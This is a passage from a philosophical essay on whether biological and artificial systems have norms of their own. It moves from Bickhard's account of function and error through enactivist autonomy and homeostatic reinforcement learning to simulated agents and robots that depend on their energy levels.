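Barandiaran and Bickhard both point to a real case, an organ that does something useful for the first time and so has no history of selection for doing it. Its usefulness is just as real then as it will be in a thousand generations, but on a history-based theory it has no function yet. Bickhard also considers such theories circular, because selection requires something useful to select and usefulness is already a norm. This objection seems weaker, because selection requires only that some animals leave more offspring than others, and a difference in numbers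 isn't by itself a success or a failure.

A defender of history can also say that many real properties depend on the past. A sunburn has to be caused by the sun, so an identical burn from a lamp isn't a sunburn, whether or not anyone is watching. Bickhard could agree and say that this proves his point, because the skin will peel the same way in both cases. The two sides seem to want different things explained. History helps explain why frogs have the wiring they have, but explaining why a frog spits out a pebble and tries elsewhere requires something that works in the present. One could combine the two accounts by saying that history fixes what a state means and detectable error explains how an animal corrects it. Bickhard wouldn't accept this, since he thinks content a system can't access isn't content for that system.

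History-based theories of function do have one clear advantage in that they separate functions from luck. On Bickhard's theory, a part serves a function when it contributes to keeping the system going. Suppose a thorn in a lion's leg happens to plug a wound and saves its life. The thorn contributes as much as any organ, but it seems odd to say it has a function. A history-based theory excludes it because no lions were ever selected for having thorns in their legs. In a note, Bickhard acknowledges that accidental contributions are a challenge, but he leaves his answer to another work.

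### A body that has to keep itself going

The light-seeking robot registered an error when the lamp went out, but it was no worse off. Bickhard uses thermodynamics to set a standard for error that matters to the system itself. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it hard enough, even in isolation, but an isolated candle flame goes out because it needs a steady supply of wax and oxygen. The flame's heat helps maintain this supply by melting and vaporising the wax and creating an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. These processes serve a function for the flame because they help it continue to exist.

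A bacterium can switch to a different activity when conditions change, whereas a candle flame can't when the wax runs low. The bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, and it tumbles when the sugar gets thinner. Bickhard thinks representation begins with creatures like this. An activity that helps keep the bacterium alive works only under certain conditions, so starting it presupposes that those conditions hold, and they may not.

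A system may still fail to detect what harms it. Suppose a chemical triggers the bacterium's sugar sensors but gives it no energy. The bacterium would keep swimming toward more of the chemical, and every step would go as expected while it starved. Similarly, a person can eat something slowly poisonous for years without noticing. So on Bickhard's theory, the need to survive sets the standard for error, but the system applies that standard only through its expectations, which are a rough guide to what it needs to survive.

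The *enactive* school, whose members include the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, also derives norms from the need to survive. It grew out of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's work in the 1970s on *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A living cell, for example, makes its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) give a broader definition of an autonomous system, which Bickhard (2016) quotes in full in *Inter- and En- activism*. Such a system must have *operational closure*, meaning that every process in it depends on at least one other process in it, though it may also need things from outside. It must also be *precarious*, meaning that its processes would run down without the rest of the network. For example, a cell's membrane holds its chemicals together, and reactions among those chemicals repair the membrane.

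Events can then be good or bad for the system, depending on how they affect the network's survival. In enactive terms, the system engages in *sense-making*. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition* (Veloz, 2025) describes this as turning neutral stimuli into distinctions relevant to continued existence. Sugar, for example, is just a molecule, but it is food to a bacterium that needs it. Closure alone is all-or-nothing, though, because a system that merely persists until it falls apart cannot tell that things are getting worse. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's ability to monitor and regulate how close it is to the limits of survival.

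Bickhard agrees with much of this, but he treats the relation between a system and its surroundings as basic, whereas the enactive definition is mainly about relations among the system's own processes. The definition also requires the system to form a unity, and Bickhard asks what the unity is in a field of crabgrass that spreads by runners, some alive, some dead and some dying. He wants to keep internal representations, which many enactivists reject.

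Bickhard also complains that "precarious" is a normative word and that enactivists never explain where its normativity comes from. This seems unfair, because the definition says only that certain processes would run down by themselves, which a chemist could check. Both sides face the harder question of whether staying in existence matters to the system itself. A forest fire keeps itself going much as a candle flame does, but few people would say that something has gone wrong for the fire when it rains. Bickhard says that he isn't calling stability good in itself, and that contributions are useful *relative to* it. This gives a standard for judging contributions, as winning does for chess moves, but it doesn't show that staying in existence matters to the flame or the bacterium.

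### Rewards for staying near a set point

Engineers can imitate part of this by making reward depend on the state of an agent's body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that bodies hold quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near a *set point*. They define the agent's *drive* as the distance between its internal state and the set point, and its reward as the amount by which an event reduces the drive. For a single quantity H with the set point H*, the simplest version is

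D(H) = |H* − H|

r = D(before) − D(after)

Let H be the agent's energy, with a set point of 100, and suppose that a meal adds 20.

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 20 | −20 |

The same meal is good for a hungry agent and bad for a full one, so the reward changes sign because of what has happened to the agent. In the room with the lamp, it changed sign only when the designer edited the program.

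The full version raises each distance to a power n, adds the results, and takes the m-th root. Keramati and Gutkin show that if n > m > 1, food is worth more to a hungrier agent, as it is to real animals. For example, if n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the distance squared. A meal of 20 is then worth 40² − 20² = 1,200 at an energy of 60, but 20² − 0² = 400 at 80.

They also prove that an agent that maximises these rewards will minimise its total deviation from the set point, as long as it discounts the future. Suppose one agent goes straight from 60 to 100 and stays there, while another drops from 60 to 20, waits a step, and then rises to 100. Without discounting, both earn 40, since the second loses 40 and then gains 80, even though it nearly starved. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the first still earns 40, but the second earns −40 + 0.81 × 80 = 24.8.

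One simulation reproduces an experiment in which animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive signal. The alcohol made their temperature fall, but the fall shrank over eight days as they learned to warm up in advance. When the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, each agent could respond to the signal by warming up or by doing nothing. On average over 500 agents, warming up became the usual choice and the deviation from the set point shrank. If the alcohol then did not follow the signal, warming up pushed the temperature too high.

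This is close to what Bickhard asks for, because the agent acts on an expectation and its own temperature shows when the expectation was wrong. But Keramati and Gutkin wanted to explain how animals learn, and the simulated agent doesn't depend on its temperature for anything except its reward.

### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio observe that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals. They argue that an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they plan to build robots that can sense threats to their own existence and would have to develop something like feelings to survive.

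Sensing a threat to itself can't be enough to give a system feelings. A smoke alarm that chirps when its battery is low detects a threat to its own working, and nobody thinks it feels anything. Man and Damasio's proposed robot would do more in response to such a threat, but it would take a further argument to show that it must therefore have feelings.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulate a version of this idea. They call a body *vulnerable* if its condition affects its ability to look after itself, so an agent finds it harder to recover as its condition worsens. Their simplest simulation has two agents, a Possessor, which has food, and a Partner, which doesn't. At each step, the Possessor can eat the food or pass it to the Partner. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and its drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low.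 An agent with high energy that doesn't get food has a one in ten chance of dropping to low.

Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and its Partner's is low. If the Possessor's reward depends only on its own drive, passing the food gains it nothing and risks a loss of about 2.9, so it eats. Yoshida and Man then added half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's. If the Possessor's energy stays high, passing lowers this total from 1.55 to 0.08, a reward of 1.47. If its energy drops, the reward is −1.47. The average reward for passing is 0.9 × 1.47 − 0.1 × 1.47, or about 1.18, compared with zero for eating.

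Possessors with the combined drive learned to share. Possessors that could see their Partner's energy level, but whose reward did not depend on it, rarely did. The same pattern appeared in two more complicated environments. So information about another agent's need made little difference until the researchers added that need to the reward, with a weight of 0.5.

In a further experiment, the Possessor could see only an outward expression of its Partner's energy, like a facial expression. It learned to read such expressions by inferring its own energy level from its own expression and comparing the result with its actual level, which is a clear case of system-detectable error. It could not check its readings of its Partner this way, but the method worked because the researchers had given both agents the same way of expressing their energy.

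Only one of the three environments has much vulnerability in Yoshida and Man's sense. In that environment, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it, and the run ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. In the other two, an agent low on energy can do everything a healthy one can until the run ends.

Other recent work puts needs into the reward or the learning rule without making the agent vulnerable. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) gives navigating agents a "motivational signal", modelled on how low energy and time pressure affect animals. The signal is a weighted sum of two terms, and as it rises, penalties discourage wasteful behaviour. This may well make a robot more efficient, but a designer chose the terms and their weights, much as a designer chose the weights for heart rate and sleep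 in the health assistant's reward.

### Who chose the set point?

The designer also chose the set point in Keramati and Gutkin's model. If she changes it from 100 to 60, the meal that was worth +20 at an energy of 60 is worth −20. She chooses the shape of the drive too. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes an alternative in which only shortages count toward the drive, so a full agent loses nothing by eating and an overfed one gains nothing by burning off the excess. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the set point to move, as a bear's might when it fattens up for winter, but in a program someone still has to write the rule that moves it or a procedure for learning that rule.

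Animals didn't choose their set points either, so feedback isn't borrowed just because its set point came from outside the system. It is more useful to ask whether the set point can be wrong for the system itself. If a doctor could reset your brain's thermostat from 37 degrees to 30, your body would try to stay at 30, and you would become seriously ill because the rest of your body works badly at that temperature. If the designer resets the simulated agent's set point from 100 to 60, the agent stays near 60 and is just as well off as before, because nothing else in it depends on that value.

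Yoshida and Man's third environment falls between feedback grounded in the environment and feedback inherited from the designer. Its agents aim for an energy level of zero. If the researchers changed this target to −0.8, the agents would aim for a level at which they couldn't move, so the target would be bad under the simulation's rules. But the researchers wrote those rules too, and could let agents move at −0.8 by editing one number.

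The systems so far differ in several ways that are easy to run together:

| System | Registers a failed action | What failure costs it | Makes its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | No | It goes out | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, within limits | It dies | Yes |
| Light-seeking robot | Yes | Nothing | No |
| Agent in the third environment | Yes | The program stops it moving or ends the run | No |
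| Real robot that must find its charger | Yes | It stops until someone charges it | No |

A system's origin seems to matter least. Veloz describes xenobots, tiny "living robots" that researchers build from frog skin and heart cells. They can move and push objects without genetic programming or control circuits. People assembled the cells, but the cells still have to keep themselves alive, and a xenobot without energy fails for reasons that nobody designed into it. If a bacterium has norms of its own, a xenobot's cells presumably do too, even though people assembled them.

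Fragility matters more, but it isn't enough, because a vase is fragile and does nothing to preserve itself. The robot that must find its charger acts to keep itself running, so it has a better claim than the vase to be a system for which error matters. Its claim is still weaker than the bacterium's, because a flat battery leaves its body intact and recharging restores it completely. A robot whose joints seized up unless it kept them oiled would be closer to the bacterium, since every failure would make the next one more likely.

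Enactivists who stay close to autopoiesis would say that even this robot lacks self-production. Veloz contrasts organisms, which constantly rebuild themselves, with machine-learning systems, whose hardware stays the same and whose goals people impose. Self-production ties a system's needs closely to what the system is, but it can't be all or nothing, because people can't make vitamin C and have to get it from food. It also isn't obvious why a robot that replaced its worn parts with ones from a shop would have less at stake than one that grew new ones. Bickhard thinks producing components isn't essential. De Jaegher and Di Paolo mention proposals that similar forms of autonomy arise in sensing and movement and in nervous activity. A habit might qualify, for example, if it needs practice to persist.

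Whether a simulated body could qualify depends on which processes one counts. Within the simulation, an agent's energy and its ability to find food can depend on each other, as closure requires. Someone who thinks that only this organisation matters could accept the agent as precarious. For Bickhard, the system has to be a physical process that maintains the conditions for its own existence. The computer running the simulation is instead maintained from outside, like his example of a vat of chemicals supplied by pumps, because it receives electricity whether the agent eats or starves.

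An engineer could change that by wiring the computer to lose power when the agent's energy reaches zero, or by making the agent earn money to pay for its electricity. Its failures would then have real consequences for the process that runs it, much as programs in Tierra needed processor time. The engineer would have chosen this arrangement, but people also arranged the xenobots. A bigger difference from a living thing is that the engineer could save a copy of the agent beforehand and restart it unchanged on another machine. Nobody can do this for a bacterium that has starved. An agent with a good backup has less to lose, though this depends on what people do with its file and not on anything in the agent.
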